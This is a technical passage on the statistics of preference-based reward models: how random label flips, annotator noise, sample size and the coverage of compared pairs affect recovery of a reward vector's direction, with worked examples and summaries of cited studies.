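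The average works even when each label is only the sign of the margin. Bruna and Hsu report that Rocco Servedio studied this case in 1999, with signs flipped at a constant rate and a rotationally symmetric distribution. Plan and Vershynin (2012), in *Robust 1-Bit Compressed Sensing and Sparse Logistic Regression*, generalise it to an unknown choice curve. Compressed sensing recovers a long vector from few measurements, and in the one-bit version each measurement gives only a plus or minus sign, much like a preference label. Their method picks, from an allowed set, the vector that correlates best with the labels. If the only restriction is a maximum length, that vector points in the direction of the average.

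The method needs the labels to have a positive average correlation, λ, with the underlying margin divided by its standard deviation. Labels that always match the margin's sign give the maximum, √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and flipping each label at random with probability η multiplies λ by 1 − 2η. The direction can therefore still be recovered when η is just under one half, although the signal is very faint. As before, the labels do not determine the reward's magnitude. If only a few features matter, the method can use that knowledge to work with fewer labels.

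Plan and Vershynin require Gaussian measurements and point out that some discrete designs make accurate recovery impossible, even without noise. To see why, suppose in the running example that both features differ by one unit in every pair, in either direction, and that the better response always wins. The more correct response then wins every pair, because correctness changes the reward by 3 and clarity changes it by only 1. The vectors (1, 3) and (0, 1) therefore produce identical labels, though they are 18 degrees apart. Bradley–Terry noise would make them distinguishable, because under (1, 3) the more correct response would win 98% of the time when it is also clearer and 88% when it is less clear.

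### When flips turn the vector

Outside the Gaussian and symmetric cases, random flips can rotate the logistic fit. Suppose each pair differs by one unit in either clarity or correctness, but not both. The fit then sets each feature's weight separately to the log-odds of its recorded win rate. With 20% flips, the clearer response wins 64% of recorded comparisons instead of 73%, which lowers the clarity weight from 1 to 0.57. The more correct response wins 77% instead of 95%, which lowers the correctness weight from 3 to 1.22. Correctness loses 59% of its weight and clarity loses 43%, so the fitted vector turns about 7 degrees towards clarity.

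That is enough to reverse some rankings. For example, a response that is 2.5 units clearer but one unit less correct than its rival has a hidden margin of 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so the rival is better. Under the fitted weights, the margin is 2.5 × 0.57 − 1.22 ≈ +0.2, so the reward model scores the worse response higher, and more data of the same kind would not correct the error.

The flips compress large log-odds more than small ones. At a flip rate of 20%, the recorded win rate cannot exceed 80%, so no weight in this design can exceed log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. Hidden weights of 5 and 50 would become 1.36 and 1.39, which would rotate the direction by 39 degrees. Gaussian pairs avoid this rotation because every feature appears in pairs with a full range of margins, and the same average slope sets the shrinkage for all features.

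Pairs with small margins also avoid this error in direction, because random flips then act like a weaker signal and the fit is close to (1 − 2η)w*. If the one-feature pairs differed by a tenth of a unit instead of a whole unit, 20% flips would give weights of about (0.60, 1.79), with an angle error below a tenth of a degree. However, each label on such a close pair carries little information.

As the flip rate approaches 50%, the angle error in the table approaches 8.6 degrees, which is the averaging estimator's error on the same pairs at any flip rate. When the fitted vector is very short, its predicted probabilities are all close to one half, and the logistic fit behaves like a rescaled average.

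In real reward models, the features are not Gaussian and do not vary one at a time. A margin that sums thousands of small, weakly related contributions may still be roughly Gaussian, which gives some reason to expect little rotation. There is less reason to expect this if a few features, such as response length, dominate the margin.

### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Wu's main experiment with reward models comes close to a direct test. It used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses, with 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Wu swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels at random and left the test labels unchanged. At each swap rate, Wu trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) with five random seeds and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) with three, using the Bradley–Terry loss for one pass through the data.

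The average margin between the chosen and rejected test responses fell steadily. In the curves Wu fitted to the results, it halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. In the linear Gaussian model, the fitted length falls at least as fast as 1 − 2η, so the average margin must halve by a swap rate of 25%. DeBERTa's result is consistent with this limit, but Gemma's is not. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption. However, Gemma's halving point is less certain because it lies between the tested rates of 30% and 50%. The limit also may not apply to either network, since neither had fixed features or necessarily reached the minimum of the loss.

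Accuracy on the test pairs fell only slightly at first. For DeBERTa it fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% swaps, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. At 50% it fell by 17.4 points to chance, since the labels no longer carried any information. As swaps increased from 0% to 50%, the share of confident, correct predictions dropped from 39% to almost zero, while confident mistakes did not become more common. A vector that mainly becomes shorter would produce the same pattern.

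Other measurements indicate that the rankings changed as well. DeBERTa models trained with 10% of the labels swapped ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from models trained on clean labels, and those trained with 30% swapped ranked 20% differently. Shrinking the reward alone would not have changed any rankings. However, random flips also increase the sampling error, and retraining alone would probably cause some disagreement, so these changes need not come from the wrong link function.

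One change was that the models relied more on length. The correlation between a response's score and its length in characters rose from 0.16 in the model trained on clean labels to 0.22 with 10% or 20% of labels swapped, and to 0.29 with 30% swapped. At 50%, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation fell to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, peaked at 0.39. Although the models at 50% had been trained on random labels, they still tended to give longer responses slightly higher scores. This tendency could come from the network's initial weights or its training, and the linear result for unlimited data covers neither.

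Wu then used the corrupted models to choose responses. A separate language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the response it scored highest among the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 (best-of-N selection). The clean reward model then scored the picks. Selection by the clean model raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the swap rate rose and was essentially zero at 50%.

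This is further evidence of a change in direction, because multiplying every score by the same positive number would leave each selection unchanged. The size of the loss is harder to interpret because the judge was Wu's own clean model, trained on human labels that were already noisy. The test therefore measured agreement with that model and may have favored the clean selector. Every corrupted model's scores for its picks also rose as N grew, but this is not evidence that the picks improved, since the best of 64 scores cannot be lower than the best of the first 32.

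### Replaced labels and less reliable annotators

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, corrupted preference labels that had seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better" with a tie in the middle. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B to predict the level, using learned thresholds on the reward difference. Their "random noise" replaces a label with a uniform draw from the seven levels. Replacing 25% of labels this way is much milder than reversing 25%, because a replaced label that was not a tie has a 3/7 chance of landing on the opposite side and a 1/7 chance of becoming a tie.

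The table shows their replacement rates converted to reversal rates, along with average scores on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two benchmarks that test whether a reward model prefers the better response.

| Labels replaced | Reversed | Turned into ties | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 4% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 7% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
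| 75% | 32% | 11% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 14% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Most of the ranking ability survives when a fifth of the labels are reversed, which agrees with Wu's results. Afsharrad and colleagues say that performance at 25% replacement matches the clean baseline. That description fits RM-Bench better than RewardBench, where the score fell by almost four points. But small differences mean little here. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the model with 75% of its labels replaced scored 72%, while the one with 50% replaced scored 62%.

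They also moved labels up or down by one level. Even with every label shifted, the RewardBench average was 84.6%, slightly above the clean result. Such a shift can turn a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference, but it cannot reverse a preference. It mainly changes how strong the preference appears, so it should do little harm to the ranking.

Sun and colleagues used existing reward models to simulate annotators of varying ability. The better response won with probability σ(bΔ), where Δ is the reward gap and b is the annotator's ability. Lowering b from 10 to 0.5 raised the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. Unlike random flips, these errors are concentrated on close pairs, and they fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Changing b only rescales the reward, so with unlimited data the logistic fit would recover the right direction at every error rate.

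With 40,000 labels, reward models trained on noisier labels still did worse at best-of-500 selection. The link function was right, so the likely cause is that each noisy label carries less information. Sun and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers to predict whether a single response would win its comparison. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as the error rate rose. The right noise model evidently did not guarantee the best ranking from a limited number of labels.

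They base a broader argument on order consistency. Choosing the best response requires only a score that ranks responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would work as well. They prove that a model that agrees closely enough with the annotators must also agree to some extent with the true order. The proof is of limited use for typical preference data, because it cannot apply unless the model matches more than 85% of the labels. Its overall guarantee is better than chance only if the model matches more than 98%.

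For random flips, a simpler argument supports the same idea. If a model ranks a share a of unflipped labels correctly, its expected accuracy on flipped labels is

η + (1 − 2η)a

This increases with a whenever η is below one half. With enough data, the model with the highest accuracy on flipped labels is therefore also the most accurate on clean labels, whatever the distribution of features. The logistic fit doesn't guarantee this, because it minimises the loss on probabilities rather than the number of wrong rankings.

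### What accuracy on pairs can hide

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it doesn't measure the length of the reward vector. It can also be the same for a vector that points in the wrong direction. In the one-feature example, (0.57, 1.22) and (1, 3) give the same ranking for every pair that differs in only one feature. Both vectors would therefore have the same accuracy on a test set built like the training set, with or without flipped labels. The error would appear only on pairs where one response is clearer and the other is more correct.

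Even on varied pairs, a small rotation reduces accuracy very little. Most of the pairs that change order have small margins, so the wrong ranking matches almost as many of their labels as the right one. With Gaussian pairs in the running example, a 7-degree rotation misranks nearly 4% of pairs but lowers agreement with unflipped labels by only about 0.4 percentage points. If 20% of the test labels were also flipped, the drop would be about 0.25 points.

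Wu's results fit this pattern. In a linear Gaussian model whose signal is so weak that even the true reward agrees with only 67% of labels (about the accuracy of the clean DeBERTa models), turning the reward vector by 20 degrees would change 11% of rankings and lower accuracy by about 1.2 points. Turning it by 37 degrees would change 20% of rankings and lower accuracy by about 3.8 points. Wu observed the same shares of changed rankings when 10% and 30% of labels were swapped, with accuracy losses of 0.9 and 4.5 points. The angles are only illustrative because each network learned its own features, but the comparison shows how a one-point loss of accuracy can accompany a substantial change in the ranking.

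Wu used a more sensitive test, comparing several corrupted and clean models pair by pair, and reliably detected even the 10% swap rate. This requires a model trained on labels known to be clean, which developers usually lack. They can instead collect labels on pairs where two plausible weight vectors disagree. In the example, (1, 3) and (0.57, 1.22) rank the responses in opposite orders for the pair with x = (2.5, −1). Under (1, 3) and a flip rate of 20%, the more correct response would win about 57% of recorded comparisons, so roughly 180 such labels would put the result two standard errors above an even split.

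## How many comparisons the direction needs

When labels are limited, even a fit that would converge to the right direction has some error. The error depends on the number of comparisons n, the number of features d and the signal strength β, which is the length of the hidden vector in units of the annotators' noise. Statisticians have worked out this dependence in detail for one case, where the feature differences are independent Gaussian variables with unit variance and the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

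### The information in one label

Suppose a developer needs to decide whether the hidden vector is (1, 3) or (1, 2.5), which point about 3 degrees apart. For each of three response pairs, the table shows how often the first response wins under each vector and roughly how many labels are needed to separate the two vectors by two standard errors.

| Feature difference | Win rate under (1, 3) | Win rate under (1, 2.5) | Labels needed |
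|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 50% | 62% | 70 |
| (0.3, −0.1) | 50% | 51% | 6,400 |
| (1, 3) | 99.995% | 99.98% | 7,300 |

The first pair is the useful one for telling the two vectors apart, because its responses differ a great deal but are about equally good. The responses in the second pair are nearly identical, so the label is close to a coin flip under either vector. In the third pair, one response is so much better that both vectors predict the same label.

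In the general formula given by Liu and colleagues, one comparison adds p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely the data determine the weights. Here p is the probability that the first response wins. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even choice, 0.045 at a margin of 3 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10.

Information adds up over independent labels. After n labels, the variance of the estimate along any one direction is about 1 divided by n times the average information per label. Errors along w* change only the length of the fitted vector, and errors in the other d − 1 directions turn it. At β = 1, a label carries an average information of 0.207 about each of those other directions. Their squared errors add, so the angle error in radians is roughly

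θ ≈ √( d / (0.207 n) )

The error therefore falls as the inverse square root of n/d, the number of comparisons per feature, so halving the angle requires four times as many comparisons.

### Three regimes

Hsu and Mazumdar (2024), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, worked out how the requirement changes with the signal strength. They measure the error ε as the distance between the fitted and hidden vectors after scaling both to length 1, which for small angles equals the angle in radians. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the best possible method needs this many comparisons:

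| Signal strength | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| Weak: β below about 1 | d / (β²ε²) |
| Moderate: β between about 1 and 1/ε | d / (βε²) |
| Nearly noiseless: β above about 1/ε | d / ε |

A rough argument explains all three rows. Tilting the hidden vector by a small angle ε changes the margin of a typical pair by about βε. When the signal is weak, the choice probabilities for nearly every pair are fairly close to 1/2, so the tilt changes them by an amount proportional to βε. The number of labels needed to detect a small change in a probability is proportional to one over the square of that change, so detecting the tilt takes on the order of 1/(βε)² labels for each of the d directions.

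When the signal is moderate, most pairs have a clear winner, so their labels are predictable. Only about 1/β of the pairs are close enough to be informative. Each of these still contributes about (βε)² of information, so the average label contributes about βε². Doubling the signal now halves the number of comparisons needed instead of quartering it.

In the nearly noiseless case, the tilt changes margins by more than the width of the noise. The true and tilted vectors rank a share ε/π of pairs differently, and on most of these the annotators almost always choose the response that the true vector favours. A single such label is strong evidence against the tilted vector. The developer therefore needs to find only one of these pairs, which takes about π/ε comparisons, rather than estimate a small difference in probability. This is why ε appears to the first power and doubling the comparisons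 now halves the error.

Hsu and Mazumdar used a different estimator for each regime and left open whether the ordinary logistic fit does as well. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) shows that it does when the signal strength β is above about 1. Once n exceeds a constant times βd, the logistic fit almost always exists, and its direction error is at most a constant times √(d/(βn)), which is the best possible rate. With far fewer comparisons than βd, the fit almost never exists, because the loss keeps falling as the vector gets longer.

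That threshold coincides with the border of the nearly noiseless regime. In *Finite-Sample Performance of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression with Gaussian Design*, Chen and Mazumdar (2026) write the error in the last two regimes as the larger of √(d/(βn)) and d/n. The second term is larger exactly when n is below βd. The faster rate, d/n, therefore applies where the logistic fit has no finite length, so a developer who wants that rate needs another way to choose a direction.

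All of these rates depend on having enough close pairs, which Gaussian features provide. Suppose every pair differs by one unit in a single feature, and one of the features has a weight of 10. Each label on that feature carries only 0.000045 units of information, so estimating the weight to within a standard error of 1 takes about 22,000 such labels. The number grows exponentially with the weight. Chardon and colleagues show that light-tailed features are not enough to prevent this. The data must also contain enough close pairs, and those pairs must still vary in every direction other than the reward direction.

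### A reward head with 4,096 features

This example uses a linear head on 4,096 features, as in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. It sets β = 1, the weak signal assumed earlier for Wu's DeBERTa models. The target error is 0.1, or 5.7 degrees, at which a fit misranks about 3% of pairs.

The formula for weak signals gives 4,096/0.01 ≈ 410,000 comparisons. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the formula leaves out the constant. With the information per label included, the logistic fit needs about 2 million comparisons. With 400,000 comparisons, its error is about 0.22, or 12.5 degrees, and it misranks about 7% of pairs. The table shows the same calculation for a weaker signal and for the running example, whose vector (1, 3) has a length of 3.2.

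| Signal strength | Labels that match the true reward | Rate formula | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 1.6 million | 6.9 million |
| 1 | 67% | 410,000 | 2.0 million |
| 3.2 | 84% | 130,000 | 370,000 |

Hsu and Mazumdar also prove a strict minimum. Any method with an expected error of at most ε for every possible direction needs at least

n ≥ ( (d − 1) ln 2 − ln 4 ) / ( 32 ε² β min(β, 1.6) )

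For the case above this is about 8,900 comparisons. No method is likely to succeed with close to that few, because the constants in the proof are loose. With 8,900 comparisons, the averaging estimator, which subtracts the mean features of the rejected responses from those of the chosen ones, would be about 59 degrees off and would misrank a third of all pairs. It needs about 2.4 million to reach an error of 0.1. In large samples the Fisher information limits other methods as well as the logistic fit, so the real minimum is probably close to 2 million.

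Preference datasets are often much smaller. With 4,096 features and β = 1, the 160,800 training pairs in Wu's experiment would leave an angle error of about 19 degrees, which misranks 11% of pairs. Real hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, so the effective number of features may be much lower than 4,096. But comparisons that share prompts or responses carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

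### What random flips cost

Reversing each label with probability η multiplies the average signal by 1 − 2η and leaves the noise at right angles to it unchanged, so restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many comparisons. Hsu and Mazumdar cite a bound of this form from Servedio's work on the averaging estimator when label flips are the only noise. The last column applies the same factor to 4,096 features, β = 1 and an error of 0.1.

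| Flip rate | Factor | Comparisons for the averaging estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2.4 million |
| 10% | 1.6 | 3.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 | 6.7 million |
| 30% | 6 | 15 million |
| 40% | 25 | 60 million |

The formula predicts that the angle error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η), which ranges from 1.25 at a flip rate of 10% to 5 at 40%. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, the error grew by a factor of 2.4 on average, which is within that range.

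Servedio's result is an upper bound for one estimator, and flips can increase the number of comparisons the best method needs by a somewhat larger factor. A 20% flip rate divides the information in an even choice by 2.8 and the information in a pair with a margin of 3 by about 11. The loss is larger at a margin of 3 because upsets are rare and therefore informative without flips, but most are errors once flips are added. At β = 1 the best method needs about 3.1 times as many comparisons with 20% flips as without, and in the running example about 3.6 times.

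Some developers collect three labels for each pair and keep only the majority vote. For close pairs, that vote carries as much information about the direction as 2.25 separate labels, so discarding the individual labels wastes a quarter of the labeling work. Developers can avoid most of this loss by keeping all three labels or by labeling three different pairs once each.

### When some vector fits every label

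A dataset is linearly separable if some weight vector ranks every training pair in agreement with its label. The weight vector in the logistic fit then has no finite length, as with noiseless labels.

Separability is weak evidence that the labels are accurate. With no more comparisons than features, a separating vector normally exists whatever the labels are. If every label is a coin flip, some vector over 4,096 features fits 8,192 labels perfectly half the time, according to a 1962 formula by J. G. Wendel that Chardon and colleagues cite. Emmanuel Candès and Pragya Sur later showed that, when d and n are both large, the data switch abruptly from almost always separable to almost never separable as n grows. For 4,096 features and β = 1, the switch comes at about 9,300 comparisons. At that point, some vector still agrees with every label, although the true vector disagrees with a third of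 them.

Developers usually minimise the loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step downhill. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where this leads when the data are separable. After t steps, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that is usually bounded

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1. Its direction is the maximum-margin direction, because no other vector of the same length has a larger smallest margin. As the vector grows, the loss on each record shrinks exponentially with its margin. Soon only the records with the smallest margins still pull on the weights, and they alone determine the final direction.

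Over t steps of gradient descent, the loss falls like 1/t, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction falls like 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves that distance. Soudry and colleagues also stress that the result is specific to gradient descent. Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight, can end up in a different direction.

In the running example, suppose the better response wins in three pairs. The winner is one unit clearer in the first, one unit more correct in the second, and one unit more correct but one unit less clear in the third. The shortest vector that gives all three pairs a margin of at least 1 is (1, 2), which is 8 degrees from (1, 3). This error comes from the particular pairs in the data, and adding more pairs would change it only if some had margins below 1 under (1, 2).

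### Too long before the fit breaks down

With somewhat more data the fit exists, but the fitted vector is usually too long. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 observations of 800 independent Gaussian features with a signal strength of √5 ≈ 2.24. That is five observations per feature, and textbooks often treat five or ten as enough for standard formulas to work. The fitted coefficients were centred on about 1.5 times the true ones. With coefficients inflated that much, the model would typically predict 99% for a pair whose true win rate is 95%.

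The coefficients were also noisier than the standard formula predicts. For features with a true weight of zero, the fitted weights had a standard deviation of 4.75 instead of the predicted 2.66. Together, the inflation and the noise make the fitted vector about 1.8 times its true length and turn it about 32 degrees away from the true direction.

The standard formula fails for the length but is much more accurate for the direction. It predicts an angle of 28 degrees, only 4 degrees less than the actual angle, because the inflation enlarges the true part of the vector along with the noise. Five comparisons per feature are far too few to recover the direction accurately, but a developer could have predicted most of the error in direction from the Fisher information.

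The inflation shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, show that when d and n grow together with d/n fixed and small, the excess length is proportional to d/n. At β = 1 it is about 3.5 d/n, or 3.6% for 4,096 features and 400,000 comparisons. They have not proved this formula for finite samples, but it matched their simulations well.

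They also describe a way to estimate the length without this bias. It uses one part of the data to estimate the direction and a second part to find the best length along that direction. Because the estimated direction is slightly wrong, that length is too short, so a further step corrects the length.

The uncorrected length can still be the right one for prediction. In Sur and Candès's setting, the raw fit has a length of about 4.0 and the hidden vector has a length of 2.24, but a vector that points 32 degrees away from the truth predicts new choices best at a length of only about 1.5. Part of each fitted margin is error, and shorter weights compensate for that error.

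### Penalties and early stopping

Developers rarely run a logistic fit to its exact minimum. They penalize the squared length of the weights, stop training early, or do both. Either one keeps the length finite on separable data and counteracts its inflation on other data, but also affects the direction.

A strong enough penalty keeps the fitted vector close to zero, so it points in nearly the same direction as the averaging estimator. The same happens when the flip rate approaches 50%. Early stopping has a similar effect. In the gradient-descent update that Chen and Mazumdar analyse, the first step from zero is exactly proportional to the average feature difference between chosen and rejected responses.

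Weakening the penalty or training for longer moves the vector from the averaging direction towards the logistic fit or, on separable data, towards the maximum-margin direction. In the example with three pairs, the feature differences add up to (0, 2), so the averaging direction gives clarity no weight and is 18 degrees from the true direction, (1, 3). The maximum-margin direction, (1, 2), is 8 degrees from it on the other side. Some intermediate penalty would therefore give (1, 3), but these three labels are not enough to determine which one.

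When the features are independent and vary equally, even going all the way to the averaging direction adds little error. In Sur and Candès's setting, that direction would be off by about 35 degrees, compared with 32 for the full logistic fit. When clearer responses also tend to be more correct, the averaging direction is off even with unlimited data. The error is 17 degrees in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5. In that case, a strong penalty or a very short training run leaves some of that error, and collecting more comparisons under the same penalty does not remove it.

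Training to convergence takes little compute if the data are not separable. Chen and Mazumdar prove that, with enough Gaussian data, gradient descent from zero closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance at each step until only sampling error is left. The number of steps grows roughly with β³. Convergence is much faster than the logarithmic rate on separable data, so label noise can make the fit easier to compute even though it makes the direction harder to estimate.

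### Noisy labels on 300,000 comparisons

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tests label noise on full reward models, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators. The paper samples 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and splits them into 300,000 separate pairs. In the clean dataset, the response with the higher reward always wins. The noisy dataset draws each label once from the Bradley–Terry model, which changes 33.6% of the labels.

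That is close to the 33% of labels that contradict the true reward at β = 1 in the linear Gaussian model. These errors fall mainly on pairs with similar true rewards, so they do less damage than random flips at the same rate. For the averaging estimator, Bradley–Terry noise at this level would multiply the number of comparisons needed by about 4, while randomly flipping 33.6% of clean labels would multiply it by about 9.

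The researchers trained models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, making one pass through the data. They used the same initial weights, pairs and order for clean and noisy labels. Each trained model chose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored the choices. The researchers recorded each model's highest average score across the numbers of candidates they tried.

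With both kinds of labels, this peak score rose roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since a 500-fold increase in comparisons raises the square root of the logarithm only from 2.5 to 3.6. Noise lowered R², the share of the variation that the curve explains, from 0.992 to 0.951 for the smaller model and from 0.989 to 0.963 for the larger one. With noisy labels, a plain logarithm fitted the smaller model's scores slightly better, with an R² of 0.954, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that noisy labels need more comparisons before the errors average out and the scores clearly follow the predicted curve.

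A close fit does not mean that the noise was harmless, because R² describes the curve's shape and not its height. The experiment also measured the reward of selected responses instead of an angle, and it trained whole networks, whose features changed during training. Its theory gives every response an independent reward, so comparing two responses provides no information about a third that nobody compared. In a linear model, every comparison helps estimate weights that apply to all responses. Also, once the direction is nearly right, correcting it further barely changes which response scores highest. The slow growth in the experiment therefore does not contradict the square-root rate for the angle error.

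## Which pairs are compared decides which directions can be seen

The sample sizes in the last section assume that feature differences vary equally in every direction, which is rarely true of preference data. Both responses often come from the same language model, so they may differ a lot in length but hardly at all in politeness. If no two compared responses differed in politeness, no number of labels would reveal how much people value it.

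### The covariance of feature differences

The covariance matrix of the feature differences describes how well a set of pairs covers each direction:

Σ = E[x xᵀ]

where E is the average over the compared pairs. For a direction v of length 1, vᵀΣv is the average of (v · x)², the squared difference between the two responses along v. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the average squared difference along one of them.

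If an eigenvalue is zero, the responses never differ along its eigenvector v, so the weight along v is not identifiable. If the eigenvalue is small but positive, unlimited data would determine the weight, but each label gives little information about it on average.

Developers can calculate Σ before anyone labels a pair, unlike the Fisher information, which depends on the unknown reward. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026), a paper on designing questionnaires, recommends the plain covariance for this reason. It also warns that enlarging a model usually creates zero eigenvalues, which only new questions can remove.

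Suppose that in 99% of pairs in the running example, one response is half a unit clearer and half a unit more correct than the other. This could happen if one writer is better at both. In the other 1%, one response is half a unit clearer but half a unit less correct. The covariance matrix then has eigenvalues of 0.495 along (1, 1) and 0.005 along (1, −1).

Labels on the common pairs depend only on the sum of the two weights, which is 4 under the hidden vector (1, 3). Labels on the rare pairs depend only on the correctness weight minus the clarity weight, which is 2. The table gives the standard errors of the estimates of this sum and difference after 10,000 labels, for this mix of pairs and for an even mix.

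| Mix of pairs | Standard error of the sum | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 99% common, 1% trade-offs | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 50% common, 50% trade-offs | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Without trade-off pairs, the smaller eigenvalue would be zero, and (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 0) would predict every choice equally well. A fit with a slight penalty on the size of the weights would end up close to (2, 2), 27 degrees from the true direction.

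### An error bound in the data's own directions

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove an error bound that holds for any set of pairs, however unevenly they vary. They assume a linear reward, feature vectors of length at most L and weight vectors of length at most B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the logistic fit ŵ satisfies

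√( (ŵ − w*)ᵀ (Σ + λI) (ŵ − w*) ) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

Here C is a constant, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the value of p(1 − p) at a margin of LB. A small positive λ keeps the matrix invertible, but λ can be zero when the pairs cover every direction.

With λ at zero, the left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the margins of the compared pairs, because (ŵ − w*) · x is the error in one margin. The labels depend on the reward only through these margins, so they can limit only the errors in these margins. In the 99% mix, a fit of (2, 2) has a root-mean-square margin error of 0.1, but its distance from (1, 3) is 1.4, about 14 times as large. That factor is one divided by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue, and it grows without limit as the eigenvalue approaches zero.

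The bound shrinks like √(d/n), as in the Gaussian case. It is of little use for estimating how many labels are needed, because 1/γ² is already about 23,000 when LB is 5.

### Penalising rewards that the data do not support

A fitted reward with a small average error on the compared pairs can still lead to poor choices. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which picking the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, however many comparisons the fit uses. They simulated it with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. As the number of comparisons grew, the margin error shrank as expected, but the choices remained poor.

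For example, suppose three responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and people compare A with B a thousand times but C with B only once. C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, and if it wins, the fit gives C a reward far above A's. Picking C instead of A loses 2 units of reward, so the expected loss is about 0.54, and more comparisons of A with B do not reduce it. The error in C's reward has little effect on the average margin error, because only one of the 1,001 comparisons includes C.

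Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic rule, which scores a response by the lowest reward that is still consistent with the data. For a single prompt and a response with features φ, this score is

ŵ · (φ − v) − f √( (φ − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ − v) )

where f is the right-hand side of the error bound and v is a fixed reference vector. In the three-response example, take B's features as the reference and let λ be close to zero. The square root is then about 1 for A and about 32 for C. As comparisons of A with B accumulate, f shrinks and A's penalty fades, but C's square root grows just as fast as f shrinks, so its penalty stays large. In the four-response problem, the pessimistic rule's loss falls in proportion to 1/√n.

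The reference vector is needed because comparisons cover only differences between responses. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Labels on this pair provide information about the second feature but not the first, which is the same in both. Without a reference, both responses would receive enormous penalties for the first feature, even though it doesn't affect the choice between them. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

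The guarantee for the pessimistic rule requires the data to cover the features of the best responses, relative to the reference, but not every direction. This is much weaker than requiring the smallest eigenvalue to be large. However, even an excellent response gets a low score if it is unlike anything in the data. Pessimism also doesn't change the fitted vector, so the angle error stays the same.

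The rule needs fixed features, so developers cannot apply it directly when they train a whole network. Zhu and colleagues point out that many developers already penalise a language model for moving away from its original behaviour during training, and see their theory as a justification for this penalty. It is cruder than theirs because it also discourages changes in directions that the comparisons cover well.

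### Coverage of the pairs that matter

Whether a weak direction does harm depends on the pairs the reward model will later rank, called the test pairs. Pukdee and colleagues measure coverage relative to those pairs with a number they call the connectivity degree. For any two reward functions the model can represent, they average the squared difference between the functions' margins over the training pairs and again over the test pairs. The connectivity degree is the smallest ratio of the training average to the test average across all choices of the two functions. If it is close to zero, two reward functions can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree strongly on the test pairs.

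For linear rewards, the difference between two reward functions is itself linear, with some weight vector u, so the ratio is

uᵀ Σ_train u / uᵀ Σ_test u

Its minimum is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_train after a rescaling that makes the test pairs vary equally in every direction. If developers train on the 99% mix and test on the even one, the connectivity degree is 0.005/0.25 = 0.02, so the root-mean-square margin error can be up to √50 ≈ 7 times as large on the test pairs as on the training pairs. The (2, 2) fit reaches this limit, with an error of 0.1 on the training pairs and 0.71 on the test pairs. For a list of items without features, the connectivity degree is zero whenever the items split into groups with no comparisons between them, such as the poems and programs discussed earlier.

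Pukdee and colleagues use this number to bound accuracy. A pair with a true margin of at least k can change order only if the error in its margin exceeds k, so for any k

accuracy ≥ P(|true margin| ≥ k) − D / (k² λ_conn)

where λ_conn is the connectivity degree and D shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. High accuracy is therefore easier to guarantee when most test pairs have large margins and the training pairs cover them well.

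They tested both factors on synthetic data with 16 items that served as both prompts and responses. A small neural network defined the true reward, and they fitted another with the same architecture. To test margins, they replaced the true rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which made the smallest margins as large as possible. This raised accuracy substantially when there were few comparisons, mainly on the closest pairs. The gain shrank as comparisons were added.

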